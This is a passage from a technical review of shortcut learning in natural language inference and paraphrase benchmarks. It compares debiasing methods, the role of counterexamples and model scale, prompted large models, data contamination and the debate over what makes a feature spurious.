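Researchers disagree about what such a loss means. Clark and colleagues call it unsurprising, because the shortcuts they remove are helpful on the original data. Schuster and colleagues explain their loss on FEVER similarly, since the giveaway phrases are just as common in its development set. Utama and colleagues see it as a warning. They argue that a model that had improved by reasoning better should still get the easy pairs right, so a loss on those pairs raises the question of whether debiasing has merely pushed the model in another wrong direction.

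In the planted-token test, a debiased model should score lower than the ordinary model when the token still tends to match the label. On test pairs where it matched 80% of the time, the ordinary model scored 86.5%, product of experts 81.3%, and the model trained with random tokens 78.9%. The ordinary model's 7.6-point lead over the model trained with random tokens could only have come from the planted token, so a debiased model that kept this lead would still have been using the token.

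With a natural shortcut, the model may be able to reach the same answers another way. A competent reader of MNLI can tell from the meaning that a sentence entails its own main clause, so ignoring word overlap would not make them less accurate. Whether a drop in accuracy is justified therefore depends on how many pairs the model can solve only with the shortcut.

Only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.6%) have the full overlap that HANS tests. If the MNLI test set has a similar share, a model that went from getting all such pairs right to getting them all wrong would lose at most about 0.6 points on them. Product of experts lost 1.6 points in the experiments of Utama and colleagues and 1.3 in those of Clark and colleagues, so most of the loss must come from pairs with partial overlap. The bias-only model also solves many of those pairs, although overlap in them is often legitimate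 evidence.

Confidence regularization gained as much on HANS as product of experts and lost nothing on MNLI, which also suggests that the loss on MNLI was avoidable. The simplest explanation is that product of experts wasted useful training examples, and that giving up the shortcut itself lowered MNLI accuracy very little.

This doesn't hold for every shortcut. Utama and colleagues also trained models to discount cues in the hypothesis and tested them on MNLI's hard pairs, which a classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets wrong. Product of experts raised accuracy on these pairs from 76.8% to 79.8% but lost about a point on ordinary MNLI pairs. Confidence regularization again lost no accuracy on ordinary pairs, but reached only 78.3% on the hard ones. Hypothesis cues are far more common in MNLI than full overlap, so it makes sense that a model loses more accuracy when it gives them up.

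Several methods have a setting that trades accuracy on HANS against accuracy on MNLI. With γ = 3 instead of 2, debiased focal loss gained another 2.7 points on HANS and lost another 1.2 on MNLI. *Learning from others' mistakes* adds some of the ordinary loss back to the product of experts, which raised MNLI accuracy from 81.4% to 83.3% and lowered the HANS score from 68.8% to 67.9%. In the work on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues gradually reduced the influence of the early-training model during training. MNLI accuracy rose from 80.7% to 81.9%, and the HANS score fell from 68.5% to 66.8%.

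A large loss of accuracy is still a reason for suspicion. *Learning from others' mistakes* also tried a stronger weak learner, with 41 million parameters instead of 4 million. The main model then got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, a record for that subset. But it got only 3% of the entailed pairs and 28% of MNLI right, both below chance. The stronger weak learner solved so many examples by legitimate means that the main model learned to avoid correct answers along with the shortcut.

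A score that doesn't fall is harder to interpret on FEVER. Giveaway phrases could identify about a third of the refuted claims, so a model that stopped using them should lose accuracy unless it reads the evidence better. Confidence regularization, forgettable examples and CausalAPM all raised accuracy on both FEVER and symmetric FEVER. The two overall scores don't show whether those models learned to use the evidence well enough to make up for the phrases or still use the phrases where they work.

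## The view that training data and scale matter more than debiasing

Fine-tuning a better pretrained model in the ordinary way can produce a larger gain on HANS than debiasing methods, which change how a model learns from a given set of training pairs. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) argue that this works because pretraining helps a model generalize from counterexamples, the few training pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong label. If they are right, progress depends mainly on how many counterexamples the data contain and how much a model can learn from each.

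### Counting the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues found 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI, about 0.19% of the training set, in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, as in HANS. In QQP they found 247 non-paraphrase pairs, about 0.07% of the training set, in which both sentences use exactly the same words, as in PAWS.

McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 pairs in MNLI that contradict the overlap shortcut. The two groups must have defined a match differently, perhaps in how they treated punctuation, capital letters or repeated words. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reports 782 such pairs in a subset of 66,000 MNLI pairs, so 727 is not an upper limit. Each of these counts is well under 1% of all the pairs in MNLI.

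### What happens when the counterexamples are gone

To test their explanation, Tu and colleagues ranked the neutral and contradiction pairs in MNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They removed increasing numbers of the highest-ranked pairs, fine-tuned several models on the remaining data, and tested them on HANS. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen pairs.

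Removing random pairs made no difference. Removing high-overlap pairs lowered the HANS scores of all the pretrained models, and with 6.4% removed, most scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. The larger RoBERTa did slightly better than the rest. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns absent from the fine-tuning data.

The 6.4% appears to refer to the whole training set, which would be about 25,000 pairs. The 727 full-overlap pairs are less than 3% of those, so the experiment does not show that they alone are responsible for the HANS score. Removing the pairs also leaves a training set in which high-overlap pairs are nearly always entailed, which makes the shortcut more accurate. The models may have failed partly because they learned the shortcut more strongly from the remaining data.

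### Larger models and more pretraining

Tu and colleagues compared five models, each fine-tuned five times. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS, Quora part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| Smaller BERT | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
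| Larger BERT | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Model size and pretraining text both help on HANS. The smaller RoBERTa scored 11.6 points higher than BERT, a larger gain than that from any of the debiasing methods tested on BERT in 2019 and 2020, and it was also more accurate on MNLI.

Ravuru and Srivastava allow a direct comparison, because they ran both models and a debiasing method in the same study. Product of experts raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8%, still well short of the 74.5% that RoBERTa reached without debiasing. The debiased BERT was also behind on every kind of non-entailed pair, with 54% for overlap, 15% for subsequences and 29% for constituents. (BERT's 54% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 19 points.)

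Scale and debiasing can be combined, however. A stronger model leaves less to correct, but debiasing can still improve it. In the experiments of Rajaee and colleagues, a second round of training on forgettable examples raised RoBERTa's score from 73.3% to 78.9%.

PAWS doesn't fit this pattern, because pretraining lowered BERT's score and the larger RoBERTa did worse than the smaller one, although the larger model's runs varied a lot. All five models scored far below the roughly 70% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase", so pretraining did not make up for what the QQP training data lacks.

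### Longer fine-tuning

Researchers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, or passes through the training data. Tu and colleagues used 20. Accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth, seemingly because counterexamples take longer to learn. On non-entailed MNLI pairs with at least 80% overlap, BERT's training loss needed more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. If so, researchers who end training when MNLI accuracy levels off are ending it too early.

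Later results on longer training are mixed. Rajaee and colleagues also trained for 20 epochs, but BERT's HANS score rose only from 63.9% to 65.8%, and RoBERTa's went from 73.3% to 73.0%. But Min, Yang and Wein (2025) note in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* that training beyond ten epochs significantly improved HANS scores in all their settings. Longer training may mostly help runs that start with low scores. Their BERT scored 52% after three epochs, close to the 53.8% baseline used by Tu and colleagues, whereas Rajaee and colleagues' BERT started at 63.9%.

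### Why PAWS needs more examples than HANS

Tu and colleagues suspected that PAWS-like pairs are harder to learn. They fine-tuned models on up to 11,990 pairs from either HANS or the Quora part of PAWS, then tested them on other pairs from the same set. Every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly, and 90% was hard to reach even with all the training pairs.

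HANS comes from 30 templates, so a model that has seen a few pairs from each has seen every construction in the test. In PAWS, each pair has its own sentence structure. To recognize that swapping "poor" and "rich" changes the meaning of "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?", a model must work out which adjective belongs to which condition. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 in HANS (counting the longer sentence of each pair), and their parse trees are deeper. BERT and RoBERTa both did worse on PAWS as length and depth increased.

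QQP therefore has a third as many counterexamples as MNLI for a pattern that takes more of them to learn. This is a reasonable explanation of the difference in scores, but the learning curves are only indirect evidence for it because they show how many HANS pairs a model needs to learn HANS. The counterexamples in MNLI are ordinary sentences that don't come from the HANS templates, and a model might need many more of those.

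Even within HANS, the gains depend on which counterexamples MNLI contains. About 85% of the 727 pairs are of the overlap type, in which the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words. Counting both labels, RoBERTa scored 88.5% on the overlap part of HANS, 70.0% on constituents and 63.9% on subsequences.

### Multi-task training

If counterexamples are scarce, one can collect more or try to learn more from each. Tu and colleagues tried the second option by training one network on several datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each dataset. To improve performance on HANS, they trained on MNLI together with SNLI, QQP and PAWS. To improve performance on PAWS, they trained on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS.

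| Model | HANS | PAWS, Quora part | PAWS, Wikipedia part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 62.5 → 68.2 | 36.1 → 45.9 | 46.9 → 52.0 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 74.1 → 72.8 | 42.6 → 51.7 | 49.6 → 57.7 |

BERT improved on both tests, but RoBERTa improved only on PAWS. QQP accuracy rose slightly, and MNLI accuracy fell by about a point. The ordinary datasets in the extra training data helped at least as much as the challenge sets. When Tu and colleagues left out HANS, BERT's PAWS score fell by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.6 points when they left out MNLI.

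A second removal experiment is more convincing than the one on MNLI because it removed so few pairs. Removing 228 QQP pairs that use the same words but are not paraphrases lowered the PAWS score from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the 36.1% from ordinary training. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, which was only extra data here, also made little difference. Most of the benefit of more than 900,000 additional pairs thus depended on a few hundred pairs in QQP.

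But the scores are still far below 70%. All 228 pairs were labeled "not a paraphrase", so without them the model may just have answered "paraphrase" more often for pairs with the same words. Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish this from a loss of understanding.

### A removal experiment with a different result

Rajaee and colleagues tested the same explanation on a debiasing method and came to the opposite conclusion. They first fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on all of MNLI, then continued training on the 66,000 forgettable examples. This subset has a higher share of counterexamples than MNLI as a whole, so the counterexamples seemed the likely reason the method works. To test this, they removed the counterexamples from the subset and repeated the second round. The table shows accuracy on HANS in percent.

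| Second round of training | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 29.3 | 98.5 | 48.2 |
| All forgettable examples | 91.8 | 55.9 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Without 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap | 93.2 | 50.3 | 92.1 | 66.1 |
| Without 6,350 non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap | 93.5 | 51.1 | 95.9 | 60.8 |

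When the 782 pairs were removed, BERT's overall score fell from 73.8% to 71.7%, and RoBERTa's rose from 78.9% to 79.1%. Rajaee and colleagues infer that the method's success does not come from these pairs.

The two results are compatible because the experiments removed the pairs at different points. Tu and colleagues never trained their models on the missing pairs with their labels. Rajaee and colleagues had already trained theirs on the pairs for three epochs in the first round, and the models could have learned from them then. A direct test would remove the counterexamples from both rounds. If the method still worked, Tu and colleagues would be wrong about extrapolation.

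The overall scores also obscure part of the effect. On non-entailed pairs, BERT kept about four fifths of its gain without the 782 pairs. RoBERTa kept less than three fifths without the 6,350 pairs, but its accuracy on entailed pairs rose almost as much as its accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell. The counterexamples in the second round contributed to the improvement but were not the main reason for it, and the main reason remains unclear.

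### Where the shortcut comes from

Rajaee and colleagues also looked for the overlap shortcut in BERT before any fine-tuning. They placed a blank between premise and hypothesis and had the model fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". BERT got 57.5% of the entailed HANS pairs right and 53.1% of the non-entailed ones, so it hardly favoured either answer. When they fine-tuned it on small samples of MNLI in the same format, the shortcut appeared almost immediately. With 32 examples, accuracy was 98.3% on entailed pairs and 3.3% on non-entailed ones.

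This suggests that the shortcut comes from the task data rather than pretraining. But BERT scored only 42% on MNLI before fine-tuning, so it may have looked unbiased because it could barely do the task. Balancing the samples by overlap helped only a little. With 512 examples, it raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 0.1% to 15.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points.

If the data are the problem, one can also rewrite them on a larger scale. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, to write new NLI pairs. They then filtered out pairs with features that predict a label too well. For a feature *x* that occurs in *n* pairs, a share *p̂* of which have label *l*, they computed

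*z* = (*p̂* − 1/3) / √( (1/3)(2/3) / *n* ),

which measures how far the share is from the one third expected by chance. As an illustration, 2,158 of the 2,419 full-overlap pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI are entailed, which gives a *z* of about 58. Values above 2 or 3 are already unlikely to be chance.

BERT models with ordinary training on the new data scored up to 13.3 points higher on HANS than those trained on the original data. The filter checks features that include word overlap, so this method uses knowledge of the shortcut, as many bias-only models do. It also nearly doubled the amount of training data. The result supports the view that data matter, but it makes the contrast with debiasing less clear, because giving a counterexample ten times the weight has much the same effect as adding nine copies of it to the data.

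### Size alone is not enough

Later models much larger than RoBERTa still learn the shortcut when fine-tuned on little data. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 69.6% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning on a small part of MNLI, with almost all its errors on non-entailed pairs. RoBERTa did better after training on all of MNLI. The counterexample account predicts this result, because a small sample of MNLI contains only a small share of the 727 pairs.

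*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* also describes a way to supply the missing information in words. During training, the model sees each example in its original form, with a correct rule for the task in front of it, and with a misleading rule in front of it. If *L*₀, *L*₊ and *L*₋ are the losses in these three cases, training minimises

*L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋).

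The minus sign discourages the model from using the misleading rule to reach the answer. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama, and from 45.1% to 50.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Putting the correct rule in front of every training example instead gave 42.3% for Llama and 43.4% for Qwen. Changing the training objective therefore still helps models of this size, but most of the problem remains.

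### Large models with a prompt instead of fine-tuning

Since about 2020, language models have been able to do these tasks from a written instruction, or prompt, without fine-tuning. The prompt can include a few solved examples, called in-context examples. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) reports that GPT-3 with in-context examples did worse than fine-tuned models on ordinary test sets but much better on the challenge sets. GPT-3 still had large gaps in accuracy between the two halves of HANS for subsequences and constituents.

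Yuan, Zhao and colleagues built a larger comparison, Shortcut Suite, in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024). It includes 3,000 pairs from each of the three parts of HANS, half of them entailed. The table shows accuracy for models given only an instruction. In each cell, the first number is for entailed pairs and the second for non-entailed ones.

| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
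|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 |
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 66.9 / 40.7 | 61.6 / 53.8 | 77.8 / 34.9 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 84.3 / 89.2 | 88.3 / 48.3 | 79.0 / 40.1 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 94.3 / 96.8 | 99.7 / 39.9 | 83.9 / 11.1 |

On HANS, GPT-4 did much better than any fine-tuned BERT model and made almost no mistakes on the lexical overlap cases. Most of the other models also detected when rearranging words had changed the meaning. Nearly all of them did worse on the subsequence and constituent cases.

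Yuan and colleagues report that larger models in the Llama series relied more on shortcuts. With three MNLI examples in the prompt, the smallest Llama 2 got between 33% and 75% of the non-entailed pairs right, depending on the part of HANS, and the largest got less than 4%. But the smallest model scored only 40% on ordinary MNLI pairs, and picking among three labels at random would get 67% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, so the smallest model's higher HANS scores are not evidence of better comprehension. The Llama 3 comparison is more troubling because the larger version was 12 points better on MNLI but 29 points worse on the non-entailed pairs in the constituent part of HANS.

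#### Prompts and in-context examples

The prompt can change the results as much as the choice of model. With only an instruction, GPT-3.5 got 83.8% of the non-entailed overlap pairs and 40.2% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right. Adding three MNLI examples to the prompt lowered those scores to 38.7% and 9.3%, while accuracy on entailed pairs rose above 90% on all three parts of HANS. The examples pushed GPT-3.5 towards answering "entailment", much as MNLI had pushed BERT.

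Examples from HANS itself raised GPT-3.5's accuracy, averaged over both labels and all three parts of HANS, from 63% without examples to 72%, while MNLI examples lowered it to 59%. Yuan and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 still did worse with HANS examples than with none, but this is true only of non-entailed subsequences and constituents.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) planted a shortcut in the prompt by choosing in-context examples from HANS in which a grammatical construction always had the same label. Some sets of examples misled both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one made GPT-4 predict the same label every time. Others, built on relative clauses, had little effect. GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead than GPT-4.

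Yuan and colleagues also had models reason step by step before answering. On non-entailed constituents, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80% to 94% and the larger Llama 3's from 11.1% to 71.6%. However, GPT-4 fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on non-entailed subsequences. Llama 3 fell from 83.9% to 48.5% on entailed constituents, so part of its improvement came from rejecting entailment more often.

Min, Yang and Wein report that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored 82% on HANS, both with no examples in the prompt and with five. When they added graphs of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the score rose to 87% or 88%, but accuracy on MNLI fell from about 90% to 75%. With the graphs, GPT-4o was more likely to answer "no" on both sets, which raised its accuracy on HANS but lowered it on MNLI.

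There appear to be no published scores on the three sets for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so 82% may not be the limit of what prompting can achieve.

#### PAWS and symmetric FEVER

Large models have had more trouble with PAWS. In Shortcut Suite, GPT-3.5 scored 74.3% and GPT-4 only 64.2%, while Gemini Pro and all the smaller models scored between 47% and 52%. These scores are not comparable with BERT's 36%. Several weak models that tended to answer "duplicate" scored almost exactly 50%, which suggests that Yuan and colleagues used a sample with equal numbers of each label, where chance is 50% rather than 30%.

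Size again explained only part of the results. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* found that two other versions of GPT-3, one with 6.7 billion parameters and one with 175 billion, did far worse on PAWS than the main version.

Word overlap also still affects how newer models represent sentences. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared how models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 internally represent a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. At every depth of the network, the sentence with similar words was sometimes closer to the original than the paraphrase was. Models trained to compare meanings had the same problem when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as who did what to whom. As with the probes of Mendelson and Belinkov, this does not show that overlap decides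 the models' answers.

Symmetric FEVER no longer seems to be used to test large models, although its design suits them well. These models have memorised many facts and can often answer without the evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed the evidence from yes/no questions about biomedicine, and models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. On symmetric FEVER, a model that answered without using the evidence would score at most 50%.

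### When nobody knows the training data

Researchers know which labelled pairs a fine-tuned BERT was trained on, but not which ones most large models were trained on. HANS, PAWS and symmetric FEVER have been public since 2019, with their labels, and many papers reprint examples and explain the trick behind them. A test is out-of-distribution only relative to particular training data, so researchers can no longer call these sets out-of-distribution without knowing what a model was trained on.

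Training on pairs similar to the test pairs can raise a model's score even if it has not memorised the test pairs themselves. BERT reached 85% on PAWS this way. Any developer who includes the official PAWS training set in a large collection of tasks gives a model the same help, perhaps without thinking of it as contamination.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model, for 13-word sequences from MNLI. They found matches for 21% of the premises but only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses. They then removed or reordered words and tested whether models did better on pairs whose premises were in the data. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and not always in the same direction. Memorisation therefore does not seem to explain much of the models' performance on MNLI. The same search would miss paraphrased copies and most of HANS, whose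 sentences average about nine words.

A better approach is to write new pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 pairs based on Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026, which none of their eight models could have seen. For 148 of them, they had ruled out well-known cues in the hypothesis, such as negation in contradictions. All eight models, including the reasoning model Grok 4.7, got between 93% and 98% of these pairs right. Current models can evidently do NLI on unseen text without such cues.

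The models may still use the cues when available. With all nouns removed, they kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on new pairs in MNLI's style, but only 37% to 57% on the pairs without cues. When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words like "not", all seven models tested kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the pairs without cues. The new pairs were not designed to have high word overlap, so they cannot replace a new HANS.

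A model that gets 95% on both halves of HANS is not treating overlap as sufficient for entailment on those pairs, whatever it trained on. It may have learned this from general reading, from a few hundred counterexamples or from HANS itself, and we cannot tell which from the score. Low scores are easier to interpret, since leaked test pairs would normally raise a score. The larger Llama 3 gets only 11% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right, and any contamination would make that failure more striking.

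## The view that test sets built to defeat models are poor measures of progress

A rising score on a challenge set does not necessarily mean that models are getting better at the task, though a low score can reveal a weakness. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to the popular practice of replacing easy benchmarks with tests that current models are sure to fail, because they think it obscures the abilities that a benchmark should measure. They agree that ordinary benchmarks have become too easy, and they cite HANS as evidence that high-scoring models still fail simple cases.

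Critics mainly object to adversarial filtering, in which researchers run a model on a large pool of examples and keep those it gets wrong. Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 examples right, and their errors are unrelated. If researchers keep only the 200 examples that the first model got wrong, it scores 0% on them and the second model scores about 80%, although the two are equally good. A model can therefore do well on such a test just by making different mistakes from the first model. Filtering also removes the kinds of examples the first model handles well, even if they test an essential part of the task.

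### Four criteria for a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl propose that a benchmark should be valid, have reliable labels, be large enough to detect real differences, and not reward models with harmful social biases.

A benchmark is valid if a model that scores clearly higher on it is better at the task. Its examples must cover the full range of language in the chosen domain, and a model must not be able to score high through shortcuts alone. HANS, PAWS and symmetric FEVER cover only part of that range by design. HANS has 30 constructions, PAWS has only pairs with high word overlap, and symmetric FEVER leaves out claims that the evidence does not settle. Each set blocks the shortcut it targets but may leave others open, such as matching words between claim and evidence in symmetric FEVER. Bowman and Dahl also warn that experts who write test examples tend to choose phenomena they already study. They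 consider this helpful for diagnosing a specific failure, but harmful if a whole field takes its priorities from the test.

Labels can be unreliable because annotators were careless, because the guidelines were unclear, or because people reasonably disagree, for example about whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". PAWS has the most reliable labels of the three test sets. After Zhang and colleagues dropped the disputed pairs, the judges' average agreement with the majority was 95.8% for Quora and 97.5% for Wikipedia. The labels in HANS follow from its templates, and linguists agreed with 97% of them, but crowdworkers agreed with only 76%. For Symmetric FEVER, agreement with the labels was 94%.

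The test set size needed to detect an improvement depends on how good the models are. Going from 80% to 81% and going from 98% to 98.1% both remove 5% of a model's errors, but detecting the first improvement takes a few thousand examples, and detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many. Symmetric FEVER, with 956 pairs, and the Quora part of PAWS, with 677, are too small to detect even the first. HANS is far larger, but pairs from the same template are so similar that they provide much less information than independent pairs would. However, most published gains from debiasing are larger than one point, so detecting them takes fewer examples.

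None of the three sets tests for social bias. Bowman and Dahl don't expect a single dataset to measure it along with everything else. They suggest that researchers write a separate test for each kind of bias and report the results next to the main score.

### Adversarial filtering and model rankings

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether filtering affects models equally. The filtering algorithm, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the internal representations that one model, the adversary, computes for each example. It removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats. Phang and colleagues filtered the evaluation data of MNLI, SNLI and two tests of commonsense reasoning, using each of 18 pretrained models in turn as the adversary. They then evaluated fine-tuned versions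 of all 18 on each filtered set.

Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. When the set was filtered with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% (chance is about 33%). The ranking also depended on the adversary. A model usually dropped several places when the adversary was based on the same pretrained model, except for the weakest models, which were already near the bottom. Stronger adversaries also left more examples whose labels the original annotators had disagreed about.

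Some of this instability is to be expected on any very hard test. If all models score between 35% and 45%, a few answers can change their ranking. On the two commonsense tests, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues found similar signs of unfairness in ANLI, an NLI set for which crowdworkers wrote examples to fool a particular model. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two parts for which it was the adversary, while most other models scored near chance. This evidence is weaker because it involves very few adversaries.

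These results don't carry over directly to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues didn't use a model to select its pairs. They chose the three shortcuts partly by considering how different kinds of model represent a sentence. They expected models without word order to learn the overlap shortcut, models that process words in sequence to learn the subsequence shortcut, and models that use parse trees to learn the constituent shortcut. All the models they tested did poorly on all three. PAWS used a language model only to find fluent rearrangements, not to find pairs that a paraphrase model would get wrong. Researchers may still have selected among whole test sets, since they would have had little use for HANS if BERT had solved it in 2019.

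The five models that Tu and colleagues compared ranked in the same order on HANS as on MNLI. But on the Quora part of PAWS, a BERT model without pretraining came second, although it was the worst on ordinary Quora pairs. All five did worse on this part of PAWS than a model that always answers "no". Rankings can therefore become meaningless on a very hard test, even if it wasn't built to defeat a particular model.

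Schuster and colleagues used a model, NSMN, to select the original pairs for Symmetric FEVER, and kept those it got right. If the originals are counted, NSMN is certain to get that quarter of the test right. On the new pairs, the selection could work against it. A model that chooses between "supports" and "refutes" from the claim alone scores 33% on them if it got every original right, and 40% if it got only 80% of the originals right. The disadvantage could be about seven points in this extreme case, but the results show no sign of it, since NSMN did slightly better than BERT and ESIM. It matters even less for debiasing studies, which mostly use BERT.

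### What makes a feature spurious

Most full-overlap pairs in MNLI are entailed, and most Quora pairs with exactly the same words are paraphrases, so anyone who had to guess from word overlap alone should guess "yes". This makes it doubtful that a good model would ignore word overlap, even though researchers often call the features behind shortcuts spurious.

The strictest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language understanding task, no single feature should give any information about the label. With two labels, this means

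*p*(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 0.5

for every feature *xᵢ*. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem, and they consider every correlation between a simple feature and a label spurious. This includes the word "amazing" in film reviews, because a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. They accept that a system that only has to sort reviews should use the word, but they want to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

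Real data don't meet this condition, because people have habits. Gardner and colleagues model a habit as a writer who draws examples from balanced data but rejects those with feature *xᵢ* and label 0 with probability *r*. Among the remaining examples with that feature, the share with label 1 is

*p*(1 | *xᵢ*) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. In 100 examples, this is half a standard error above 50%, too little to notice, but in 10,000 it is more than five. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes such a correlation easier to detect but doesn't remove it. Gardner and colleagues found that in SNLI even words like "for" and "to" correlate significantly with the neutral label.

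Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares this definition with one based on causation. If reviewers tend to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review. But in "The pizza was delicious", replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense. A feature can also matter without predicting anything on its own. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither "delicious" nor "isn't" predicts the sentiment, although changing either word would reverse it. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that predict the label even though changing them would not affect it. Correlations alone don't identify these features, so finding them takes knowledge of the task.

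*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes two looser uses of "spurious". Some researchers apply it to a correlation with no apparent reason, such as the one between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI. Others apply it to a correlation that fails to generalize to new contexts. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient for the label. They also added an obviously irrelevant feature to MNLI by ending some hypotheses, mostly in neutral pairs, with "!!". The table applies the five definitions to this feature and to the shortcuts in the three test sets.

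| Sense of "spurious" | Word overlap | "Did not" in a claim | Planted "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label for no apparent reason | No | Debatable | Yes |
| Fails in new contexts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts the label on its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts the label, but changing it would not affect the label | No | No | Yes |
| Is not sufficient for the label | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Word overlap and "did not" are real evidence, though a model can misuse them, while "!!" is not evidence. The difference mattered when Joshi and colleagues removed information about a feature from RoBERTa's internal representations, step by step. Removing information about "!!" had little effect, but removing information about overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, which are the pairs that debiasing is supposed to help with. This fits Mendelson and Belinkov's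 finding that overlap is easier to detect in debiased models.

HANS is compatible with this view of overlap, because it only penalises a model for treating overlap as sufficient for entailment. The objection is stronger against methods that try to make a model ignore overlap. A model that is unsure about a full-overlap pair and guesses "entailment" will usually be right on MNLI but only half the time on HANS, so some errors on HANS may be guesses that would be sensible on MNLI.

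### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky wrote their paper largely in reply to Gardner and colleagues. They doubt that researchers can remove shortcuts by balancing data, either by adding examples or by filtering out easy ones. Larger models keep finding subtler correlations. On HellaSwag, a filtered test of commonsense reasoning, accuracy rose from 47% for the first baselines to 93% for later models.

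Their example of too little balancing is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorize the four phrases, and may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Removing this shortcut requires also balancing pairs of words, and the same problem can recur with longer phrases.

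Balancing a dataset too much removes what the model should learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, whose output is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither bit predicts the output alone, but together they determine it. If examples are added until each pair of bits occurs equally often with each output, the pair no longer predicts the output. In general, balancing every combination of features up to the length of the longest text leaves no learnable signal.

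The groups in symmetric FEVER have the same structure as XOR, in that the label can be determined from the claim and evidence together but not from either alone. The set therefore meets the condition of Gardner and colleagues for every phrase. The combination of claim and evidence must stay unbalanced, because the model should use it to determine the label. Word matching, which solves the whole Tim Roth group, relies on the same combination, so balancing could not rule it out there without destroying the task.

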